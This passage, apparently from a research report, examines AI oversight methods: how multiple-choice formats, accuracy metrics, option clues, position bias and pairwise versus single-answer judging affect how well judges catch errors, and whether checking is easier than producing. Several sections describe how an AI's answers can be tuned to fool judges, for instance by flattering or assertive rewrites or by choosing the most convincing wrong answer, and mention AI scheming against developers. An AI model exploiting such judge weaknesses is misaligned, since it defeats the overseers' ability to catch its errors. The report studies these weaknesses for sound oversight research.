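According to the formula, adding options should reduce the share of lucky guesses and so make scores more reliable. Michael Rodriguez tested this in a 2005 meta-analysis covering 80 years of research. He concluded that three options are usually best and found that more did little to improve the statistical quality of questions and tests. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have* (2018) quotes his recommendation of one correct answer and two plausible distractors. Questions with three options are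 also quicker to write and answer, so an exam can include more of them.

The formula predicts average scores fairly well. Removing one of four options should raise accuracy by (1 − *k*)/12, or about 4 points if test-takers know half the answers. Rodriguez found an average rise of about 4 points. In a 150-question listening test described in *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (2024), adding a fifth option lowered accuracy from 57% to 54%, as the formula predicts.

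The formula is less accurate for individual questions. In *Fixed or mixed* (2013), Zoanetti, Beaves and colleagues gave one group of medical practitioners a test with four options per question and another group the same test with three. Under the formula, having one fewer option should have raised accuracy on each question by between 0 and 8.3 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 27 points on one question and fell by 15 on another. The effect depends greatly on which distractor the examiner removes.

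Many distractors attract few test-takers. In *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, Kilgour and Tayyaba (2016) found that 55% of 1,920 distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, and 18% were chosen by none. Wolkowitz, Foley and Zurn (2023), in *A Method for Converting 4-Option Multiple-Choice Items*, point out that a four-option question with one rarely chosen distractor is in effect a three-option question. They also quote Rodriguez's view that test-takers rarely guess blindly, but first eliminate the least plausible options. The 5% cut-off exaggerates the problem on easy questions. If 86% of students answer correctly, at least one of three distractors must fall below 5%.

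More options can help when they are plausible. In the listening test, five-option questions separated strong from weak test-takers better than four-option questions did. *A Simulation-Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options* (Guo, Zu and Kyllonen, 2018) started from a test with eight options per question and concluded that about five would be best. Three is a sensible default for examiners who struggle to think of good distractors, but some tests may work better with more.

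*Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* (Al-lawama and Kumwenda, 2023) reports that scores in Rodriguez's meta-analysis changed most when the number of options fell to two. Going from three options to two raises the chance of guessing correctly from 33% to 50%, and it lets anyone who can rule out one answer identify the correct one. Many oversight experiments use exactly two options. Adding a third would reduce the number of correct guesses if judges found it believable, and an AI's own mistakes may be more believable than the wrong answers examiners add to fill a list.

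### When most answers are right

A judge who accepts every answer catches no errors, but is still 90% accurate if 90% of the AI's answers are right. A judge's accuracy should therefore be compared with the share of the more common kind of answer, right or wrong, rather than with the 50% expected from choosing between two verdicts at random.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a study of how well language models recall and check facts, corrects for guessing by subtracting the accuracy a judge would get by always giving whichever verdict is correct more often. If a share *α* of the answers is wrong, the corrected score is accuracy − max(*α*, 1 − *α*). When 10% of answers are wrong, a judge has to be more than 90% accurate to score above zero.

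This correction can make a useful judge look worse than useless. The careful overseer from the opening section accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones. The table compares that overseer with one who accepts every answer, at increasing levels of AI accuracy.

| Judge | Right answers | Accuracy | Minus larger share | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 81% | +11 points | 75% | 0.76 |
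| Careful | 90% | 87% | −3 points | 75% | 0.70 |
| Accepts everything | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% | 0.41 |
| Accepts everything | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 50% | 0.47 |

When 90% of the answers are right, the careful judge gets a negative corrected score despite catching six of every ten errors. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects six of the ten wrong ones but also nine of the 90 right ones, so accepting every answer would be more accurate. The score would be fair if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, but accepting a wrong answer is often worse than rejecting a right one.

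Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For the careful judge, it is (90% + 60%)/2, or 75%, however often the AI is right. Any judge who ignores the answers gets 50% on average. For example, one who accepts a random 80% of them accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues use balanced accuracy in their experiments.

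Balanced accuracy does not show how far a developer can trust a rejection. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the careful judge rejects 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Macro-F1 accounts for this through precision, which is why the careful judge's score falls from 0.76 to 0.70. But macro-F1 changes with the share of right answers even when the judge behaves the same way, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Elasky and colleagues chose it because that share varied between their settings and because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the AI.

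None of these measures corrects for how easy the wrong answers are to spot. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A judge who does well at rejecting answers like "Banana" may still accept many like "London".

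## Clues in the options and side-by-side comparison

Rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France takes very little knowledge, but the judge does have to read the question. Sometimes a judge can find the right option without doing even that. Suppose the question is hidden and these are the options:

- It grows back thicker.
- It grows back darker.
- It grows back faster.
- It grows back the same as before.

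One test question asks what happens to hair after shaving. Three of the four options are versions of the same myth, that shaving changes the hair. The last option, which is correct, is the only one that doesn't describe a change, so someone who picks the odd one out will answer correctly.

Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out works well on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that then had four options per question. Chandak and colleagues report that this prompted a second version with only one wrong option per question, so that neither option can be the odd one out.

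The dice question from earlier has a different kind of clue. Two of its four options, 48% and 52%, add up to 100%, which suggests that one is the answer and the other comes from forgetting to subtract from one. A judge who guesses between these two without seeing the question will be right half the time, twice as often as by guessing among all four.

### What a model can learn from the options alone

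To find out how common such clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They tested it on questions not used in training. The last column below is corrected for guessing, as described in the previous section.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
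|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, but the model saw neither the images nor the questions. On TruthfulQA v2, the model scored 83%, even though this version was meant to stop people from exploiting the options.

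Qwen3-4B may have beaten chance partly through memorization, since its original training data could have included these benchmarks. Memorization can't fully explain the result, because DeBERTa, a smaller model that is older than several of the benchmarks, also beat chance after the same kind of additional training.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for it, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. The trained model did slightly better with ten options than with four, even though the extra options should have made guessing much harder. The added options most likely look different from the original ones. If the model could spot all six and then did as well on the other four as it did on MMLU, it would get 39%, close to its actual score of 41%. This is only a rough check because the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions.

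Other results also suggest that options written by a model contain more clues. Chandak and colleagues tested an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written every question and option. Their trained model got 61% right without seeing the questions.

Clues are also hard to remove, because filtering out those that one method finds can leave many that another can use. HellaSwag questions involve choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and models can answer up to 70% of them without seeing the text. Chizhov and colleagues selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which a model that is given only the options, without being trained on them, does worse. But the model that Chandak's team trained on options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

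### Whether judges use the clues

These results show that the clues exist, but as Chandak and colleagues point out, a judge who also sees the question may not use them. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so it seems to have learned many of the clues from the training examples. Human overseers rarely get thousands of examples with the right answers marked, although someone who judges the same AI for months might pick up some of its habits.

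Clues also make no difference on questions the judge can already answer. Suppose a judge knows 70% of the answers on MMLU-Pro. Guessing blindly on the rest would give it 73% accuracy, while following clues that lead to the right answer 41% of the time would give it 82%. For a judge who knows only 20% of the answers, the same clues would raise accuracy from 28% to 53%. This assumes the clues work equally well on easy and hard questions. If so, they matter most for weak judges, which are the ones scalable oversight experiments use.

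The value of a single clue is easy to calculate. Suppose that a qualifying word such as "usually" appears in a share *p* of right answers and a share *q* of wrong ones. A judge who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the one with the qualifying word, and guesses if both or neither have it. If the two answers are independent, the judge's accuracy is:

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

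With *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, the judge is right 70% of the time without understanding either answer.

A judge can still use such clues when answers are shown one at a time. If half of the answers are right and the judge accepts only those with a qualifying word, accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of right and wrong answers that contain one. This is again 70%. Showing single answers does prevent tricks that depend on contrast, such as picking the odd one out or noticing that two figures add up to 100%.

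### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer in a certain place, such as first, whatever it contains. Unlike the clues above, it does not depend on who wrote the answers, and a developer can control their order.

Suppose a judge knows 40% of the answers to a set of two-option questions and picks the first option 80% of the time on the rest. If the right answer always comes first, the judge's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 88%. If it always comes second, accuracy is 52%. According to Kenton and colleagues, a debate study by Khan and colleagues (2024) always put the correct answer first in the runs that used a single order. A judge that preferred the first answer would have looked better in those runs than it was.

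One remedy is to randomise the order. The judge in the example would then be right 70% of the time, the same as a judge who knows 40% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. The other remedy, which Khan and colleagues recommend, is to ask every question twice with the order swapped, though this doubles the judge's work.

Kenton and colleagues compared randomising the order of the two answers with judging each question in both orders. They measured position bias by the average position of the answer the judge chose, where 1.5 means no bias because the right answer was equally often first and second. Judges were often biased, and more so in debate than in the other protocols. This may be because debate adds another kind of order, with one debater's argument always appearing before the other's in the transcript. Using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and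 only slightly reduced its variance, so they concluded that randomising is enough.

That seems right for an experimenter who wants to know a judge's average accuracy. A developer who needs individual verdicts to be correct may still want to swap the order, to see which verdicts depended on position. If each guess is independent, the judge who knows 40 answers in 100 and leans towards the first option on the other 60 will contradict itself on about 41 questions when asked in both orders. About 84% of its verdicts on the other 59 will be right, compared with 70% when the developer asks once. The developer can then discard the contradictions or send them to another judge.

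### Judging answers one at a time

A judge who sees only one answer cannot favour the answer shown first or be distracted by a second one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested whether judging answers one at a time makes AI judges harder to mislead, using four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers started with pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of realistic conversations, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. When judges compared the two answers directly, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When the researchers inferred the preference from separate scores on a 1-to-7 scale, it flipped in about 9%. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

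A second test used instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. Both answers in each pair followed all the instructions, but one also had an irrelevant feature such as an assertive tone. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting instructions and let them declare a tie, which was always the correct verdict. When comparing the answers directly, judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, depending on the judge. When they scored each answer separately, 85% to 93% of pairs got identical scores.

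A plausible explanation is that comparing answers draws attention to their differences, and when two answers are equally good at what matters, only irrelevant differences remain.

However, a judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, but its scores would be useless. A coarse scale can also give two answers the same score when one is slightly better. And MT-Bench has no answer key, so the rewriting may have improved some losing answers, in which case the judge was right to flip. The formatting test avoids this last problem because the researchers had checked that both answers complied.

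A better test would use pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* includes such a test. The researchers took answers that broke one, two or three formatting rules, made them sound more assertive, and compared them with answers that broke none. They conclude that separate scores reflect quality better than side-by-side comparisons. However, the judges were much weaker than current models, and breaking a formatting rule is a simpler mistake than most that overseers have to catch.

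### A test with research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested recent models in both formats on the much harder task of deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The task has no answer key, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 motivating questions, such as what research would help when defences score well in tests but fail in real use. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after the discussion. They also limited how often a single proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

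To estimate how well an expert would do, they compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not joined the same discussion, and the two agreed on 77% of pairs. This figure depends on the filtering, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and across all levels of confidence. The estimate also ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit on repeated proposals happens to remove.

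The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the most accurate. Its score is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer is better evidence, although no other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

When Fable 5 scored each proposal separately, its scores implied the right preference 58% of the time, compared with 60% when it saw both proposals together. The difference is about two pairs, and with a sample this small, the real gap could easily be several points in either direction. The 60% also averages versions with and without the motivating question, while separate scoring always included it. There is no good evidence that either format is more accurate for this task.

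The order of the proposals strongly affected some models. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order, the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave to each proposal changed by 25 percentage points on average, the largest shift of any model. But its answers also changed by 16 points when they asked again in the same order, so ordinary inconsistency accounted for much of the shift. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders.

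Showing judges the motivating question caused another problem. The instructions told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this when both proposals responded to the same question, compared with 5% when they responded to different questions. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points for pairs that shared a question.

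There were only 18 such pairs. The five models averaged 29% correct on them with the question visible and 47% with it hidden, a gain of about three pairs per model. Removing the misleading clue raised their accuracy from below chance to about chance, so they still weren't good judges. On pairs from different questions, hiding the question made no difference on average.

These results don't show that models have poor research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments on a given problem and draw conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computation. A model in that test sees the outcome of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a judge choosing between two proposals never finds out whether either would have worked.

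### The case for comparison

People use rating scales differently. Suppose a lenient rater would give a good proposal 5 and a poor one 4, while a strict rater would give them 3 and 2. If the lenient rater scores only the poor proposal and the strict rater scores only the good one, the poor proposal scores higher, 4 to 3. Either rater would have ranked the proposals correctly by comparing them directly.

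The human data in *TASTE* fit this pattern. The 77% agreement estimate mostly comes from pairs in which different researchers may have scored the two proposals. When Baig and colleagues used only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Only 50 of the 92 pairs met this condition, and they may have been easier to judge.

A simple model shows how much comparison could help. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score, and scores average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If half the answers are right and the judge accepts those scoring above 0.5, accuracy is 69%. If the judge instead sees one right and one wrong answer and picks the one with the higher score, accuracy is 76%. In that case the judge is correct whenever the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is above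 zero, and this difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2.

Now suppose that judges' strictness also varies, with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy of separate verdicts falls to 64%, but comparisons by a single judge stay at 76% because the judge's strictness affects both answers equally and cancels out.

Comparing two answers removes what they have in common and keeps their differences, including differences in style. If an assertive tone adds half a point to the judge's impression of every wrong answer, accuracy falls from 76% to 64% in pairs and from 69% to 60% for single answers (with no variation in strictness), so comparison remains slightly more accurate. This model doesn't explain why judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* changed their preferences four times as often when comparing. Presumably they gave more weight to tone when they could contrast two answers, and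 the coarse scale hid some of tone's effect on separate scores.

Comparison has other drawbacks. Scoring 50 proposals separately takes 50 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 1,225. A judge's choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. And the better of two answers may still be wrong. One compromise is to have the same person score several answers side by side, as *TASTE* did with three proposals at a time. This keeps the scale consistent and still shows when all the answers are poor.

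### Options written to win

Test writers use distractors to find out who knows the answer. They want the wrong options to attract people who don't know it, but have no interest in misleading people who do. Any clues they leave are accidental, and good test writers try to remove them. Kenton and colleagues usually picked distractors at random, so nobody had chosen them to fool a particular judge.

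An AI's answers, by contrast, change in training to suit the judge, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. As a result, a clue that once helped the judge can become misleading. In the earlier example, qualifying words appeared in 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a judge who relied on them was right 70% of the time. If training leads the AI to use such words equally often in right and wrong answers, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. If the words appear in 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, it falls to 35%. A developer who had tested the judge on exam questions would still expect 70%.

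*Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports that a model can raise its leaderboard rank by adding features that AI judges favor, which gives lower-quality answers an advantage.

An AI can also write many answers and submit only the most convincing one. Suppose it can predict the judge's impressions exactly, and it shows the judge the most convincing of ten wrong answers beside one ordinary right answer. In the simple model above, the judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to about 32%, with no change in the judge's ability.

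Something similar may have happened by accident in *TASTE*. Before any researcher saw the proposals, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate many candidates and keep the best over several rounds. Opus 4.6 had rated all the surviving proposals highly, so it may be unable to detect most of the remaining differences in quality. When it later judged the finished pairs, it scored 45%. Other models may miss some of the same differences, which would help explain why so few did better than chance.

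The judge does better when both the right and wrong answers are selected for how convincing they are. In the same model, accuracy rises to nearly 90% if the judge compares the most convincing of ten right answers with the most convincing of ten wrong ones, because selection makes both answers more convincing and the judge's impressions less variable. This assumes that right answers tend to seem more convincing to the judge before selection. If wrong answers are more convincing on some topic, the same selection makes the judge more likely to choose them.

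## Whether choosing and checking are easier than producing an answer

Hopes for scalable oversight rest largely on people being able to judge work they couldn't have produced. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. But some tasks are harder to check than to do. The difficulty of judging also depends on whether the overseer chooses between answers or checks a single one.

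### Perfect judges

Chandak and colleagues compare how hard selection, verification and generation are by imagining an oracle for each, a device that always does the task correctly. If an oracle for task X can also do task Y, then X is at least as hard as Y.

A verification oracle, which tells us whether a given answer is correct, can also be used to select the correct answer from a list. For example, to find the chance of at least one six in four rolls of a die, we could give it 17%, 48%, 52% and 67% one at a time and choose the figure it marks as correct.

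A selection oracle is only reliable when one of the options is right, so it can't verify an answer. Suppose we want to know whether 67% is right, and we offer the oracle 67% and a figure we know to be wrong, such as 17%. If it returns 17%, then 67% must be wrong too, because the oracle would otherwise have picked it. But if it returns 67%, either 67% is right or both options are wrong, and we can't tell which.

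The exception is a list that covers every possible answer. The chance of a six, to the nearest percent, can take only 101 values. If the oracle were given all of them, it would return 52%, which shows that 67% is wrong. "Safe" and "unsafe" also cover every answer to whether some code is safe. An overseer choosing between them is therefore doing verification, and having two options makes the task no easier.

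Adding "none of these" to a list of options removes the guarantee that one of the listed answers is correct. Choosing between 67% and "none of these" is the same as judging whether 67% is right, so an oracle that never fails on such lists can verify any answer. Chandak and colleagues note that this format essentially turns multiple choice into verification, because the test-taker has to judge each option independently.

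Adding "none of these" as an option also makes elimination less useful to ordinary judges. An overseer who can only rule out 67% can choose correctly between 52% and 67%, but with the added option they still have to decide between 52% and "none of these". This works only if "none of these" is sometimes the right answer. If it is right on one question in five, an overseer who always picks the one figure they can't rule out will still be right up to 80% of the time.

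### Producing an answer and checking one

If a question has only one right answer, a generation oracle, which produces correct answers, can also be used to check proposed ones. Suppose the proposed chance of getting at least one six in four rolls of a die is 67%. The oracle returns 52%, so we conclude that 67% is wrong. We must also be able to recognise the same answer in another form, such as 671/1296. For questions like this, producing the answer is at least as hard as checking it.

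*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can also generate answers by testing candidates until one passes, so the gap between the two tasks depends on how long the search takes. For the dice question, the search takes at most 101 tests. For other questions, it is impractical. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but there are more than 10⁹⁹⁶ primes of that length, and no known shortcut makes the search practical. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check can also be solved quickly, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

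Generating an answer gets easier when a question has many right answers. If one in 20 possible answers is right, guessing at random and checking each guess takes 20 tries on average. Checking doesn't get easier in the same way, and it can be much harder than generating. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program stops. Checking can still be easy when there are many right answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and anyone can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit.

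The halting example is somewhat unfair to the verifier. The writer needs only one program and can choose one they understand, while the verifier has to handle any program anyone might write. An overseer could make the task easier by requiring a proof that the program halts, or by rejecting every program that doesn't obviously halt. This would mean rejecting some good programs, which may be acceptable.

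### A judge who makes mistakes

Real judges are uncertain, which gives selection a second advantage over verification. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, measures a judge's sensitivity by d′ ("d-prime"). This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the judge's average impressions of right and wrong answers. The simple model in the previous section had a d′ of 1.

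Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the judge favours neither verdict, the accuracy is:

- one answer alone: Φ(d′/2)
- one right and one wrong answer: Φ(d′/√2)

A judge who sees one answer does best with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each, while a judge who sees both answers can use the whole distance d′ between the averages. The difference between two uncertain impressions is √2 times as uncertain as either impression alone, but the judge who sees both answers is still more accurate.

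| d′ | One answer alone | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% |

Each row describes one judge with the same ability in every format. Correcting for guessing doesn't make the formats comparable either. For the judge with a d′ of 1, the corrected scores are 0.38 for one answer, 0.52 for two options and 0.40 for four.

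A judge's leniency cancels out when they compare two answers, as the previous section showed, but it lowers their accuracy on single answers. If the judge with a d′ of 1 sets their cut-off one standard deviation too low, they accept 93% of right answers but also 69% of wrong ones, and their accuracy falls from 69% to 62%.

We can estimate d′ from verification results by converting the two acceptance rates to positions on the normal curve and subtracting. The careful overseer from the opening section accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. The model predicts that this overseer would be right 86% of the time when choosing between two answers, compared with a balanced accuracy of 75% when judging one at a time. A gap of that size would therefore be no reason to think the overseer understood the answers better in pairs. The prediction fails if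 overseers use different evidence when comparing, for example by paying more attention to tone.

### How models do at all three tasks

Chandak and colleagues measured how well models of several sizes select, verify and generate answers. They tested Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro and older Qwen2.5 models on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Selection was by far the easiest task. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to the limit of both benchmarks when choosing from options, but even the largest models, with 32 billion parameters, generated correct answers only about 60% of the time. Verification scores were close to generation scores, and smaller models were worse at verification.

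Much of the gap between selection and verification could come from the strict scoring for verification, so the gap doesn't show that checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. The model was given each option separately and got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a model that labels 95% of options correctly would pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of questions if its errors were independent. In the signal detection model, a judge with the same accuracy per option would pick the right answer from all ten options 94% of the time.

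The models also didn't always succeed at both tasks on the same questions. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B passed the verification test on about 50% of questions and wrote the correct answer on about 52%. Chandak and colleagues' agreement statistic implies that the model passed both tests or failed both on about 72% of questions, passed only verification on roughly 13%, and only produced the correct answer on roughly 15%.

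An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023), argued that models' ability to produce content can exceed their understanding of it. It found that models could match or beat people at producing text and images, yet did worse than people on questions about such content, including selecting the right answer. Because this compares models with people, it doesn't show that selection is harder than generation for a model.

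Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a model judging what it can't produce. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they trained small models to judge Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but there is no known fast way to find them in general. On new networks, two kinds of reward model scored the valid route above an invalid one 98% and 99% of the time. The kind that reached 99% can also generate routes, but it produced no valid ones.

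This is possible because the second kind scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a billion to one in 100 million and doesn't change the probability of invalid routes. The valid route now gets a clearly higher score, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues call the task verification, but each test paired a valid route with an invalid one, so it was selection as this report uses the term.

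### Recalling facts and checking them

Recalling a fact takes no calculation, so any gap between generating and verifying facts must have a different cause. Davidson and colleagues compare this gap to the difference between recall and recognition in people. To study how it arises, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts, then asked the models to supply the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training.

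The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At one stage, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but in one small model it persisted throughout. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

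They also rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer. The models switched to the new answer on open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Nothing in the training indicated that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world updates often leave this out too. An AI judge in this state could approve work that relies on outdated facts, even though it would give the current answer if asked directly, so generation is the better test in this case.

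Commercial models show some signs of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a particular position in the US singles chart in a given week. The models were better at rejecting random songs from the top ten than songs that had held that position a week earlier or later.

The commercial models also verified some facts better than they recalled them. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When asked to verify a score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. However, guessing would score 50% on verification and almost nothing on recall. Correcting for guessing lowers verification accuracy to 68% and narrows the gap from 34 points to 18.

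Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about the score of one of these games and ask GPT 5.4 to check both scores, one of which is right. If its errors are independent, it will accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. The other 27% or so of the time, it will accept both or neither, which doesn't settle the disagreement. Its acceptance rates correspond to a d′ of about 2. Signal detection theory therefore predicts that it would pick the right score 92% of the time if it had to choose between the two, though Davidson and colleagues didn't test this.

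Longer reasoning didn't noticeably improve either generation or overall verification. It did make OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

### The argument for relying on checks

Jan Leike made an influential case that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he led alignment research at OpenAI. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike proposed that AI should eventually do most of this research, while people concentrate on evaluating it. For this to work, three things have to be true:

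1. Checking work takes less ability or effort than producing it.
2. This holds for the tasks that matter, including alignment research.
3. It still holds when training has optimised the AI to pass the check.

Leike supports the general claim that checking is easier than producing with examples from mathematics, where some problems have solutions that are quick to check, and from everyday life. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be close to random if these evaluations didn't work. He also gives exceptions, such as that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else's squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture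 of a dog than to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

These examples show that checking often takes less effort than producing, but the check can still be inaccurate. In Leike's own example, a shopper can judge a nutritional supplement with much less effort than it takes to make one, but can't measure what is in it. He notes that many supplements don't contain what the label says.

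His evidence from academic research has a similar weakness. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, which is impressive for about 1% of the effort. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time. The actual agreement was only about 40% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. The committees could also have agreed for bad reasons, such as a shared preference for fashionable topics.

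### Flaws that buyers don't notice

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that checking is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he attributes a different view to Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who he thinks is too optimistic about delegating work. Wentworth says that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his fridge or keyboard, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice them when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research done by AI to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

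Wentworth also argues that the P versus NP question has little bearing on most real problems. The question concerns problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, but he doesn't know how to write down a procedure that would confirm which fridge is best for him by his own long-term values. In another of his examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, a worker may still be unable to tell whether their own part was to blame.

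Defenders of Leike's principle can reply that checking need only be easier than producing. By that standard, a fridge with hidden flaws is a counterexample only if building a better fridge would be easier than finding the flaws. One commenter on Wentworth's post adds that buyers have limited time and can still benefit from a product that someone with much more time could improve.

This reply works for fridges, where a buyer only needs something better than they could make themselves. It is less convincing for oversight, because some tasks have a minimum standard. If an overseer would need ten years to build a safe AI system and one year to find the fatal flaw in someone else's, checking is ten times easier. But an overseer who has only a month will probably miss the flaw. Safety depends on how often the overseer accepts flawed work in the time available, which we can't infer from how much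 easier checking is than generating.

How easy the check is also depends on what the overseer is checking for. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth asks how he could know that a contractor's code has no security holes. Formal verification could prove mathematically that the code meets a specification, but he thinks writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code. Both can be right, since a website can work well for its users and still have security holes.

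### Whether alignment research is easy to check

Some alignment research is easy to check because its results can be scored. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and that their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Benchmarks existed for these failures, so the agents and their overseers could see whether a method worked.

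Other parts of the field have no such measure. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, acknowledged in April 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the field includes tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It focuses mainly on the overall assessment that an AI system is safe, which includes an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming against its developers. Researchers can't check that estimate against an answer key before relying on it.

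Adding reviewers helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. If five reviewers make independent mistakes and are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. The vote doesn't correct a blind spot that all five share. AI judges may not help much either, since they scored close to chance on the research proposals in *TASTE*.

Leike also argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research, the field is in trouble with or without AI, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else and every developer would have to find a solution independently. This is a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but it isn't evidence that it is. The argument also leaves out that people can rely partly on a human colleague's track record and motives when they can't follow every step, and have less reason to do that with an AI whose motives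 are in question.

### Work designed to pass the check

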